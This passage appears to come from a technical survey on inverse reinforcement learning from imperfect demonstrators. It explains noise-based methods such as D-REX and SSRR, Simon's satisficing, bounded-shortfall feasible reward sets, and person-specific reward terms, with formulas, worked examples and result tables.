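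Suppose a learner observes the careful walker but assumes that demonstrators ignore their future slips. The detour lowers the walker's score by 2 points with no apparent benefit, and the walker takes it too consistently for it to be a slip. The learner therefore has to attribute the detour to a preference. For example, it may infer that the walker dislikes each of the ten squares along the edge by more than 0.2 points. A robot that used this inferred reward would make the same detour even if it never slipped, and would keep making it after someone fenced off the cliff.

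The opposite error seems more dangerous. If a walker ignores the chance of slipping and walks close to the edge, a learner that assumes they planned for slips will infer that they hardly mind falling. The inferred reward then gives a robot no incentive to protect anyone from a fall.

### Adding noise on purpose

Brown and colleagues used epsilon-greedy noise as a tool. They wanted a machine that performs better than its demonstrator, and they had only a few mediocre demonstrations and nobody to say which were better. Their method, D-REX (for "Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation"), makes the demonstrations worse by known amounts and learns from the difference:

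1. Train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This is behavioural cloning, and the result is a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone many times with epsilon-greedy noise, at several slip rates from almost 0 up to 1.
3. Rank the runs by slip rate, with less noise counting as better.
4. Fit a reward, represented by another neural network, so that the total reward of a higher-ranked run exceeds that of a lower-ranked one. The loss function is a softmax over the totals of each pair.
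5. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under this reward.

Noise can reveal what the demonstrator was trying to do. If a simulated robot falls over more often as the noise rises, falling is probably bad. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably doesn't matter. The learnt reward can then favour behaviour even further from the noisy runs than the demonstrations were.

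This needs more noise to mean worse behaviour. Let c be the probability that the clone takes the best action, and assume as Brown and colleagues do that c is the same in every state. With slip rate ε, the chance of a mistake at each step is

(1 − c)(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 1/n) = 1 − c + ε(c − 1/n)

This rises with ε exactly when c is greater than 1/n, that is, when the clone does better than random choice. The formula counts mistakes rather than lost reward, so Brown and colleagues also measured performance directly on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. Performance fell almost steadily as they added noise, down to the level of a random policy.

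They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. It covers any learnt reward that is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1:

J(optimal) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here J is the expected return under the true reward, and e is the largest error of the learnt reward in any state. The remaining term, d, measures how far the learner's policy is from the optimal one, as the largest difference between their discounted totals of any feature. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the guarantee requires the demonstrator's expected return to be more than 2 points below the optimum, even if d is zero. The guarantee is therefore easier to obtain with a bad demonstrator than with a good one. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward. Noise does not appear in the condition, but the noisy runs are meant to make e small.

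Rankings can help with this because each comparison between two runs rules out every reward that doesn't score the preferred run higher, including the reward that is zero everywhere. Brown and colleagues estimate that each random, correct comparison halves the set of wrong rewards, so seven would eliminate about 99% of it. D-REX's comparisons aren't random, and some may be wrong, so this estimate helps explain why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it does.

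D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It scored 77% higher on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 418% higher on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On the game Q\*bert it scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Without Q\*bert, the average improvement on Atari was 39%. On Pong it scored −9.5, far below the demonstrations' average of 3.7. These figures somewhat overstate D-REX's typical performance, because Brown and colleagues trained each policy three times and reported the best result under the true reward.

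None of this shows that people err at a constant rate. The algorithm added the noise to a clone, and the demonstrators in these experiments were partly trained reinforcement-learning agents. D-REX relies on random actions making performance worse, which can be true whatever caused the demonstrator's own mistakes. If those mistakes are random, the clone may already perform slightly better than the demonstrator, because it learns the usual action and leaves out the slips.

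Researchers have nevertheless cited D-REX as if it supported the model. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) mentions epsilon-greedy approaches as models of human sub-optimality, citing D-REX and a 2016 paper on scheduling, *Apprenticeship Scheduling*, by Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues. In an extended version of the scheduling work, *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), Gombolay and colleagues explain that they chose this noise as a deliberately hard test. They expected it to be worse than human error, because a person who makes a mistake is more likely to pick the second- or third-best task than a random one.

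In that test, a simulated expert assigned twenty tasks to two workers, and with probability ε picked one of the wrong tasks at random. In this version, each wrong task therefore has probability ε/(n − 1). An algorithm learnt to copy the expert's decisions without inferring a reward. It reached at least 90% accuracy, both in picking tasks and in recognising when to schedule nothing, from five perfect schedules or from fifteen with mistakes in 20% of decisions, so it could still learn the rules despite random slips but needed more data. Gombolay and colleagues' remark about second-best choices is an argument for noise that depends on value, as in the Boltzmann model.

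### How fast noise ruins a policy

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) argues that this discards information and adds a false assumption. Given three runs with increasing noise and fixed total rewards for the least and most noisy, D-REX's loss is smallest when the middle run's total is exactly halfway between the other two, whether that run had 50% noise or 1%. The proof treats the three totals as free numbers, but a real network has to build them from rewards for individual states that the runs may share, so the effect is probably less exact in practice.

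To find the real relationship, Chen and colleagues added noise to trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, which they describe with four parameters:

performance(ε) = y₀ + c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀)))

The parameters y₀ and c set the height and scale of the curve, x₀ sets its horizontal position, and k sets its steepness and direction. The fitted curve had an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX implies.

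Their own method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), starts with adversarial IRL, in which a reward network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own runs while the policy learns to get more of that reward. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with this first reward, and fits the S-curve to the scores. It then trains a second reward so that each run's total equals the height of the curve at that run's noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise to the policy during the adversarial stage, so the reward network can learn about bad states too.

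Chen and colleagues' headline result is a correlation of about 0.95 between the learnt and true rewards, against about 0.75 for D-REX. The details are more complicated, because they tried both methods on runs from different sources:

| Source of the noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Behavioural cloning | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
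| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The 0.75 appears to include a correlation of 0.797 for D-REX on Hopper that came from ordinary adversarial IRL runs. With cloning, which D-REX is meant to use, the correlation was about zero, but SSRR did no better from the same runs. So on Hopper the improvement came mainly from better data. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the curve accounted for most of the improvement.

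Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored about three times as much as the average demonstration, and nearly twice as much as policies trained on D-REX's rewards. For both methods, Chen and colleagues fitted the reward five times and kept the version that correlated best with the true reward, which is impossible in a real task. They also tested one task with human demonstrations, in which a robot arm was guided through five weak topspin strokes at table tennis. The robot succeeded on 75% of its own strokes, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

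Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, tested which steps of SSRR mattered. They found that the S-curve was not essential. On Hopper, straight lines and exponential curves gave better average scores than the S-curve, while on HalfCheetah the results varied too much from run to run to rank the curves. Hand-drawn curves that weren't fitted to anything gave comparable and often better results on HalfCheetah. When they skipped the curve and trained the second reward to reproduce the scores from the first, the policies failed to beat the demonstrations.

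Cui and colleagues therefore suspect that the learner succeeds mostly because the rule "noisier is worse" gives it a direction in which to extrapolate. If so, D-REX's basic assumption is more useful than SSRR's criticism implies. But they tested only two tasks, with three runs per setting, and both tasks reward running faster, which is easy to extrapolate from running slowly.

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raised two objections to random noise itself. First, a random action does little harm while a robot is standing idle but a lot in the middle of a manoeuvre. Second, some behaviour is worse than random, and adding noise will hardly ever produce it. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards scores much lower.

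Their alternative, S3RR, produces bad policies by handicapping training. They gave the adversarial learner fewer demonstrations or smaller networks, or used a penalty that pushes many of the policy network's weights to zero. On HalfCheetah, the penalty produced a correlation of 0.996 with the true reward and a policy that scored 8,022, against 2,853 for SSRR. On Ant, all three handicaps led to policies that scored 61% of the best demonstration, compared with 253% for SSRR. A stronger handicap didn't always make a policy worse. Policies trained with penalty settings of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one trained at 10 acted randomly, so ranking by handicap put some runs in the wrong order.

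The same experiments suggest that correlation is a poor measure of a learnt reward. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of demonstrations, the correlation was about 0.94 on both robots, but the resulting policies did worse than the demonstrations in both cases. A reward can be accurate for most runs but inaccurate for those a policy produces when trained to maximize it.

### Slips that aren't random

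In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the constant error rate but drop the assumption that errors are uniformly random. They note that ILEED, an earlier method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise, still made this assumption. In their model, each action by demonstrator i comes from the optimal policy with probability αᵢ, and otherwise from a bad policy that all the demonstrators share, so 1 − αᵢ is in effect the demonstrator's error rate. The learner knows neither the rates nor the policies.

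A learner can still make progress by comparing demonstrators. Pan and colleagues train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. If Anna acts well more often than Ben, an action more typical of Anna is probably good. The algorithm alternates between scoring actions this way and re-estimating each person's αᵢ from the scores. An expert has to label a few examples because the comparison alone can't show which of the two policies is the good one. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as a reward. In simulated control tasks, this method outperformed earlier ones, even when every demonstrator's αᵢ was between 0.05 and 0.15.

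Assuming that demonstrators share the same bad policy is a strong assumption. If one driver speeds and another takes needless detours, they differ in how they drive badly as well as how often. Like the epsilon-greedy likelihood, the scores also don't distinguish an action that is slightly worse than the best from one that is disastrous, because they estimate how likely an action is to be optimal.

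## Settling for good enough: satisficing demonstrators

The Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy models describe how often a demonstrator misses the best action. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned whether people look for the best action at all. To find it, a person would have to list every option, foresee its consequences and put a value on each, and he saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed that people examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, a strategy he named satisficing in 1956.

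The main argument for satisficing is how much effort it saves. In chess, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. A player who wants a good move rather than the best one can stop searching after finding one that leads to a clearly won position. Simon tried this on two middlegame positions and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

We can write the idea as a choice rule. The demonstrator meets options o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, in that order. Let v(o) be the value of an option under the demonstrator's reward, such as its Q-value, and let the aspiration level L be the lowest value that the demonstrator accepts. The demonstrator takes option o_T, where

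T = the smallest k for which v(oₖ) ≥ L

### What a rejection reveals

Suppose the driver needs petrol and passes four stations on the way to work. They charge 192, 189, 181 and 170 cents per litre, in that order, and the driver can see only one price at a time. The driver passes the first two and stops at the third. Under the satisficing rule:

- The third station's value is at least L.
- The first two stations' values are below L.
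- The fourth station's value could be anything, because the driver hadn't seen it.

If only the price matters to this driver, the highest price they accept is at least 181 cents and less than 189. A learner that assumed the driver knew all four prices and chose perfectly would instead infer that something about the third station is worth at least 11 cents a litre to them, because they paid that much more than necessary.

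Suppose the driver stops at the same station on the way home, when the stations come in the opposite order. The driver has now passed and rejected the cheapest station, so its value must be below L and the driver must care about something besides price. The learner finds out nothing about the two more expensive stations. The driver chose the same station from the same four both times, so the learner can't interpret the choice without knowing the order of search.

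If the learner doesn't know the order in which the driver considered the options, it can fit any reward to any record by supposing that L was very low and the driver took whatever came first. Simon recognised the same limit in predicting behaviour. A house seller receives offers in a definite sequence, but for a chess player, he wrote, "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". Most demonstrations are more like the chess game. For example, a recording of a person guiding a robot arm doesn't show which other movements the person considered.

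If the learner knows the order in which the driver considered the options, and the threshold L stays the same, it can infer more from several trips than from one. Every option the driver ever accepted is worth at least L and every option they ever rejected is worth less, so each accepted option is worth more than each rejected one, even if the two never appeared on the same trip. The learner can therefore sort the options into two groups, but it can't rank them within a group. It also can't tell how large the differences in value are, because applying the same increasing function to every value and to L would leave every choice unchanged.

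A single rejection rules out the reward that is zero everywhere. But the rule is as brittle as the assumption of optimal behaviour. If the driver passed a station last week and stops there today at the same price, a fixed L gives the record a probability of zero.

People may also have a separate aspiration level for each attribute of an option. Simon mentions someone who compares jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work, and takes one only if it is satisfactory in every respect. An acceptance is then more informative, because the option must have met every level, while a rejection is less informative, because the learner doesn't know which level or levels the option missed. A reward that is a weighted sum of features also doesn't fit this kind of demonstrator, since no salary would make up for an unacceptable climate.

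### Aspiration levels that move

Simon expected the aspiration level to rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and to fall when they don't. A falling level ensures that the search ends. More persistent people might look for more options instead of lowering their level.

Let Lₖ be the level when the demonstrator meets option k. The accepted option satisfies v(o_T) ≥ L_T, and each rejected option satisfies v(oⱼ) < Lⱼ. Subtracting one from the other gives

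v(o_T) − v(oⱼ) > L_T − Lⱼ

If the level L has fallen by 10 since the demonstrator rejected option j, the accepted option may be up to 10 worse than option j. For example, a driver who passes a station charging 189 cents and later pays 195 with a nearly empty tank does not necessarily prefer expensive petrol. The learner therefore has to know how fast L changes as well as the order of search. Simon, who called the principle vague, gave the direction of the change but not its speed.

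In one case the speed follows from a calculation. An appendix to Simon's paper considers a house seller who knows the probability of every future offer. The best acceptance price on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by Wednesday:

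- On Wednesday the seller takes any offer and can expect $15,000.
- On Tuesday the seller should therefore accept $15,000 or more. Half of all offers reach this, and they average $17,500, so a seller who still has the house on Tuesday can expect 0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250.
- On Monday the seller should accept $16,250 or more.

A seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can be acting optimally when they refuse $16,000 on Monday and take $15,500 on Tuesday, even though this looks like satisficing with a falling aspiration level. Simon thought real sellers don't know these probabilities, so they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

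Whether satisficing is a mistake depends on what the person could have known. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research and distinguishes two kinds of situation. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising when a person knows the probabilities and can work out the best action, but it can do better than more complicated strategies when nobody can determine the best action. An IRL learner usually has the full list of options and their consequences, so it may count a choice as a deviation even when the demonstrator did as well as they could with what they knew.

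### Aiming to be acceptable

Since the order of search is rarely recorded, modern methods keep only part of Simon's theory. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, keep the aspiration levels but don't try to infer the reward. In their example, a novice lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily, and may be content with any landing that isn't a crash. The aim is a machine whose landings would also satisfy the novice, even though it never learns the novice's standards.

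An aspiration in this method consists of a set of weights w, a threshold ν, a start time and an end time. A flight meets the aspiration if its cost between those times, calculated with w, is below ν. A pilot can have several aspirations at once, perhaps one for the whole flight and another for the last few seconds. These aspirations can change between demonstrations as the pilot improves or gets tired.

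The method assumes that cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, and that no weight is negative. If the machine's flight scores no higher than the demonstration on any feature, its total cost is no higher either, whatever the weights. The demonstration was acceptable to the pilot, so the machine's flight must be acceptable too, at least for aspirations that concern the whole flight. The learner doesn't need to know w or ν.

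Shah and colleagues measure how far the machine is from this goal with a quantity called subdominance:

subdominance = Σₖ max(0, 1 + (fₖ(machine) − fₖ(demonstration)) / mₖ)

Here fₖ is the total of feature k over the flight, and mₖ is the margin by which the machine should beat the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration scores 3 for distance and 2 for rotation, the machine scores 1 and 2.5, and both margins are 1. The distance term is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 and the rotation term is max(0, 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Training therefore pushes the machine to rotate less, and this demonstration has no further influence on distance.

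The machine soon beats poor demonstrations by the full margin. They then stop affecting training, which concentrates on the good ones. A variant of the method compares segments of flights and trains on the pair where the machine does worst. This variant can learn from an excellent touchdown even if the rest of that flight was bad.

The algorithm, MinSubFI, uses reinforcement learning to minimize subdominance. Shah and colleagues also prove that if M of the N training demonstrations still influence the final policy, the policy will on average be acceptable for at least a fraction 1 − M/N of new demonstrations from the same source. With 20 influential demonstrations out of 100, that fraction is 80%. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy and that the achievable combinations of feature totals form a convex set.

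In most experiments, the demonstrator was a mediocre reinforcement-learning policy that supplied 100 demonstrations per task. Acceptability in the table below is how often a method's runs matched or beat demonstrations on every feature, divided by how often one demonstration matched or beat another on every feature. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. T-REX, the forerunner of D-REX, fits a reward to ranked demonstrations, and the version in the table used the same cost features as MinSubFI.

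| Task | Acceptability: MinSubFI | GAIL | T-REX | True return: demonstrations | MinSubFI | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2.64 | 2.24 | 0.00 | 116 | 198 | 200 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 113 | 268 | 256 | 195 |
| Hopper | 1.63 | 6.40 | 0.00 | 858 | 1,470 | 601 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.93 | 3.99 | 0.00 | 686 | 1,591 | 1,595 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 1.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 891 | 1,688 | 489 | 90 |

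Of the three methods, only MinSubFI scored above 1 for acceptability on every task, though GAIL scored much higher on two of them. T-REX got high returns on several tasks but was never acceptable by this measure. On cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, T-REX kept the pole upright but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrator did.

Acceptability somewhat favours MinSubFI, which trains for it. Acceptability also depends on which features are listed. One variant of MinSubFI, which learnt its own features from comparisons between demonstrations, had the highest acceptability of any method on lunar lander, at 2.24, but an average return of −269.

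Shah and colleagues used human demonstrations only once, on lunar lander. The version of MinSubFI in the table averaged 193 against the pilots' 173, while the best existing method, behavioural cloning, averaged −75. But the other four versions of MinSubFI averaged between −487 and 6, so this is weak evidence that the approach works with people. The experiment also didn't test how the pilots chose their actions, so it provides no evidence that they satisficed.

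MinSubFI produces a policy but doesn't estimate the weights or thresholds. That is enough to copy a skill, but not to infer what the pilot cares about. The researcher also has to supply the features and know that less of each is better, which already specifies a good part of the reward.

### Capping the shortfall

Another approach keeps the reward but replaces the aspiration level with an allowed shortfall δ, an upper bound on how much expected return the demonstrator loses compared with the best policy:

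(return of the best policy under r) − (return of the demonstrator's policy under r) ≤ δ

The learner keeps every reward r that satisfies this condition. It makes no assumption about why the demonstrator is suboptimal, so it can handle habits and gaps in knowledge as well as random mistakes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses such bounds to combine data from an optimal demonstrator with data from imperfect ones. A racing team, for example, may have data from a professional, test drivers and trainees. The professional's choices show which action is best, and the other drivers' choices limit how bad the alternatives can be.

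Suppose a driver whom the learner knows to be perfect always takes the motorway. The learner can then infer only that the river road is worse by some amount ζ ≥ 0. A second driver takes the river road on six mornings out of twenty, and so loses 0.3ζ per morning on average. If the learner knows that this average loss is at most 1.7 minutes, then ζ is at most 1.7/0.3, or about 5.7 minutes. The true figure in our example is 5.4.

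For longer tasks, Poiani and colleagues split each reward into potential shaping and a penalty ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action that the optimal demonstrator never takes. For demonstrator i, and for each state where a trip could start, the constraint is

Σₛ Dᵢ(s) Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ δᵢ

where Dᵢ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The penalty for any one action is therefore at most δᵢ/(Dᵢ(s)πᵢ(a | s)). If a demonstrator with a small allowance often takes an action, the action can't be very bad. The constraint doesn't involve the shaping part, so that ambiguity remains.

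An imperfect demonstrator is most useful if they act differently from the optimal one but do almost as well. A demonstrator who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information about the reward. The same is true of a demonstrator whose allowed shortfall from the optimal return is 1/(1 − γ) or more, where γ is the discount factor, because no shortfall can be larger than that when rewards are between 0 and 1.

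The extra information requires extra data. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, h the permitted error in the estimated set and p the permitted chance of a larger error. Even with only an optimal demonstrator, the number of samples a learner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

SA(S + log(1/p)) / (h²(1 − γ)²)

Poiani and colleagues show that imperfect demonstrators can add a second requirement, in proportion to

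q²S log(1/p) / (h²π_min), with q = δ_max/π_min

Here δ_max is the largest allowance and π_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which any imperfect demonstrator takes an action. The result covers cases where q is below 1. Rare actions require more samples because the limit on an action's penalty involves dividing by the action's probability, and small probabilities take many observations to estimate accurately. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to optimal when q is at most 1. The results are theoretical, and the paper leaves practical algorithms to future work.

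### Learning without a perfect demonstrator

Kim and colleagues do without an optimal demonstrator, so the learner no longer knows which road is better. Let g be the motorway's advantage in minutes, which is negative if the river road is faster. The second driver, who takes the river road on 30% of mornings, loses an average of 0.3g minutes per morning if g is positive and 0.7 times the river road's advantage if g is negative. With an allowance of 1.7 minutes, g must lie between −2.4 and 5.7. The first driver from earlier sections, who takes the river road on one morning in twenty, loses 0.27 minutes on average. With an allowance of 0.3 minutes, this driver's choices put g between −0.3 and 6.

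Both conditions must hold, so g lies between −0.3 and 5.7. The lower limit comes from the better driver and the upper limit from the worse one. The lower limit nearly rules out a preference for the river.

To apply this to any task, Kim and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy d(s, a), the share of discounted time it spends taking action a in state s. The return, scaled by 1 − γ, is then r·d, the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a) over all states and actions. A reward is feasible if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

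v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) for every state and action

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ₀(s)v(s) − r·dₖ ≤ δₖ for every demonstrator k

where P gives the transition probabilities and μ₀ the probability of each starting state. Any v that satisfies the first line is at least as large as the best achievable return from each state. The second line then ensures that no demonstrator falls more than δₖ below the best. Each demonstrator adds one linear inequality, so a standard linear-programming solver can search the whole set.

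The rewards must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Without a fixed scale, the learner could satisfy any allowance by multiplying every reward by a tiny number.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. The set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator falls short by more than their allowance under some reward still in it. This is likely if the demonstrator has a small allowance and does things that nobody else has done, because that rules out rewards under which only the familiar actions are valuable.

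Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close the set comes to the right one, both assuming that the allowances are large enough to keep the true reward in the set. Let d* be the occupancy of the truly optimal policy. For each reward in the set, measure how far d* falls short of the best policy for that reward, and let Gap be the largest of these shortfalls. If Gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every reward in the set.

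The first guarantee is

Gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + δ)

where the minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancies and allowances, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two occupancies. The set is therefore nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average allowance.

The second guarantee doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. It states that Gap ≤ η if, for every reward r̃ under which d* falls short by more than η, there are a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal such that

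(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0 and δₖ − η ≤ (shortfall of k under r′) ≤ δₖ

The proof adds two distances. Under r′, demonstrator k is at least δₖ − η behind the optimal policy, π′, and the first condition puts k even further behind π′ under r̃. Under r̃, π′ is itself more than η behind the best policy. Demonstrator k is then more than (δₖ − η) + η = δₖ behind the best policy under r̃, so the learner can reject r̃.

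The guarantee relies on tight allowances and on mistakes that still count as mistakes under the wrong reward. It can't hold if no demonstrator takes the right action. Suppose the only driver takes the river road every morning and has an allowance of 5.4 minutes. This driver is optimal under any reward that favours the river road, so the learner can't rule out those rewards, no matter how strongly they favour it.

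The linear constraints avoid a problem with fitting one reward to everybody's choices. Kim and colleagues construct an example with two actions, in which one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and many bad ones always take the worse one. With enough bad demonstrators, maximum entropy IRL assigns the worse action a higher reward. The feasible-set method gives the bad demonstrators such a large allowance that their choices don't constrain the reward. The proof fixes each person's β in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate β from the data.

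In a similar example, a T-REX-style ranking method gives all the reward to a mediocre action, but the example compares the perfect demonstrator only with the worst one. The same method gives the reward to the right action when comparisons between the perfect demonstrator and the mediocre ones are included.

### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The task was to reach one corner, and 20 portals offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only some of the portals and took the best route it could using those. The learner saw 100 trips from each demonstrator and used the same allowance of 0.1 for every demonstrator. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learnt reward, averaged over 20 maps.

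| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, who know from one portal up to all twenty | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, who knows one portal (separate runs) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last row, no demonstrator is close to optimal, yet the feasible-set method recovered a reward whose optimal policy is nearly the best possible. Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators walk past any given portal. Maximum entropy IRL infers what people want from what they do most often, so adding more demonstrators of this kind hardly improves its results.

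The comparison put the maximum entropy method at a disadvantage. The method used β = 1 for every demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues neither tuned nor estimated this value. The demonstrators' errors also came from ignorance and were the same on every trip, so any model of random noise would fit them poorly. The difference might be much smaller with demonstrators who make mistakes at random.

The measure itself has a weakness, because a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero.

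A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often a fully correct answer got a higher learnt score than one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy IRL, again with β = 1, averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 they attribute to a constant reward.

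The feasible-set method had an advantage here beyond the allowances. To choose one reward from the set, it looks for the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline known to be bad:

r̂ = the feasible reward that maximises r·(d̄ − d_base)

where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy. In the arithmetic test, the baseline answer had "unknown" in place of every tool. With all five demonstrators, four out of five write "unknown" at any given step, while the baseline always does. Subtracting the baseline leaves a positive weight of 1/5 on the correct tool and a negative weight of 1/5 on "unknown". The method was therefore given an example of exactly the mistake it had to avoid. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the allowances and how much from the baseline.

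### Who sets the allowance?

The learner needs a value for δ before it can infer the reward, even though δ measures a loss of that same reward. A racing team could estimate a test driver's δ from lap times, but only because it already knows that the driver wants to be fast. When the aim is to find out what a person cares about, there may be no similar measure from which to estimate δ.

The constraint excludes little or nothing if the allowance is too large, and it can exclude the truth if the allowance is too small. The driver who takes the river road on six mornings out of twenty loses an average of 1.62 minutes per morning. If the learner sets the allowance at 1 minute, it will conclude that the motorway is at most 3.3 minutes better, when the true difference is 5.4 minutes.

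The basic method would not reveal this error. A reward with the same value everywhere gives every demonstrator a shortfall of zero, so it satisfies any allowance. The feasible set is therefore never empty, even if the allowances are wrong.

Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown allowances by starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring performance on held-out data and how badly the learnt reward violates the constraints. This is reasonable if there is some independent test of good performance. They acknowledge that a more principled method is still missing.

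The learner also has to avoid choosing a flat reward. Picking the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a bad baseline does this whenever the set contains a reward that separates the two. Kim and colleagues offer two further remedies:

- The learner can require that any action nobody has demonstrated is worse than the best available action by a fixed margin. This is risky when every demonstrator is imperfect, since the best action may be one that nobody took.
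- If the learner knows that demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j by at least some amount c, it can add the constraint r·(dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ c. No flat reward satisfies this for a positive c. The set can then become empty, which would at least warn the learner that some of its assumptions conflict.

### What the cap leaves out

An allowed shortfall is sometimes called satisficing because the demonstrator does well enough without being optimal, but it constrains behaviour much less than Simon's theory does. Simon's rule predicts which option the person will take, given the aspiration level and the order of search, whereas a bound on the shortfall allows any policy that loses no more than δ on average, including one that picks at random among nearly equal options. The bound doesn't assign probabilities to actions, so a Bayesian learner would need a further assumption to use it as a likelihood.

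The bound also does not account for search. In the petrol station example, it includes the driver's stop at the third station but not their decision to pass the first two. Under Simon's rule with a fixed level, passing those two and stopping at the third shows that the third is better.

The bound assumes more than Simon did in requiring the driver's choice to be close to the best option, even if the driver never saw that option. If the fourth station cut its price from 170 cents to 120, a satisficing driver with the same aspiration level would still stop at the third, but the shortfall would rise from 11 cents to 61. A learner that allows a shortfall of 20 cents would then have to conclude that the driver likes something about the third station.

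## Rewards that differ from person to person

Sometimes the driver really does like something about the third petrol station. A fourth account of imperfect demonstrators starts from this possibility. It assumes that person i pursues

rᵢ(s, a) = r(s, a) + wᵢbᵢ(s, a)

where r is the reward that everyone shares, bᵢ is something extra that this person cares about, and wᵢ sets how strongly they care about it. Someone who looks careless when judged by r may be pursuing rᵢ steadily and well.

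A driver might enjoy the river road as much as saving eight minutes. The river road's Q-value is then −23 + 0.9 × 8 = −15.8, which is higher than the motorway's −17.6. An observer who counts only minutes sees a loss of 5.4 minutes every morning, but the driver is not making a mistake.

The best argument for this account is that it explains errors that consistently favor the same option. Suppose a driver takes the slower river road on fifteen mornings out of twenty. If the driver cares only about travel time, neither kind of random noise can make the river road the likelier choice, because even completely random choices would split the mornings evenly. A personal bonus for the river road worth about 8.2 minutes, with β at 0.545, predicts the fifteen-to-five split.

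The weight wᵢ is useful when several people like the same thing to different degrees. Otherwise, choices depend only on the product wᵢbᵢ, so from here on bᵢ stands for that product.

### An untested suggestion

At the end of *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and two colleagues suggested modeling suboptimality as person-specific additions to the task reward, and named epsilon-greedy noise and satisficing as alternatives. They observed that their own model, MSRD (Multi-Style Reward Distillation), has the same form as the personal additions. But they had built MSRD for experts who all do a task well in different styles, and they left suboptimal people to future work.

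Their only citation for the idea that suboptimality might take this form is *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), which describes AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rewarded the program for winning and, in some training games, also for following a strategy taken from a human game. The extra reward depended on how closely the program matched the human player's first twenty buildings and units, and on whether it went on to produce the same kinds of things.

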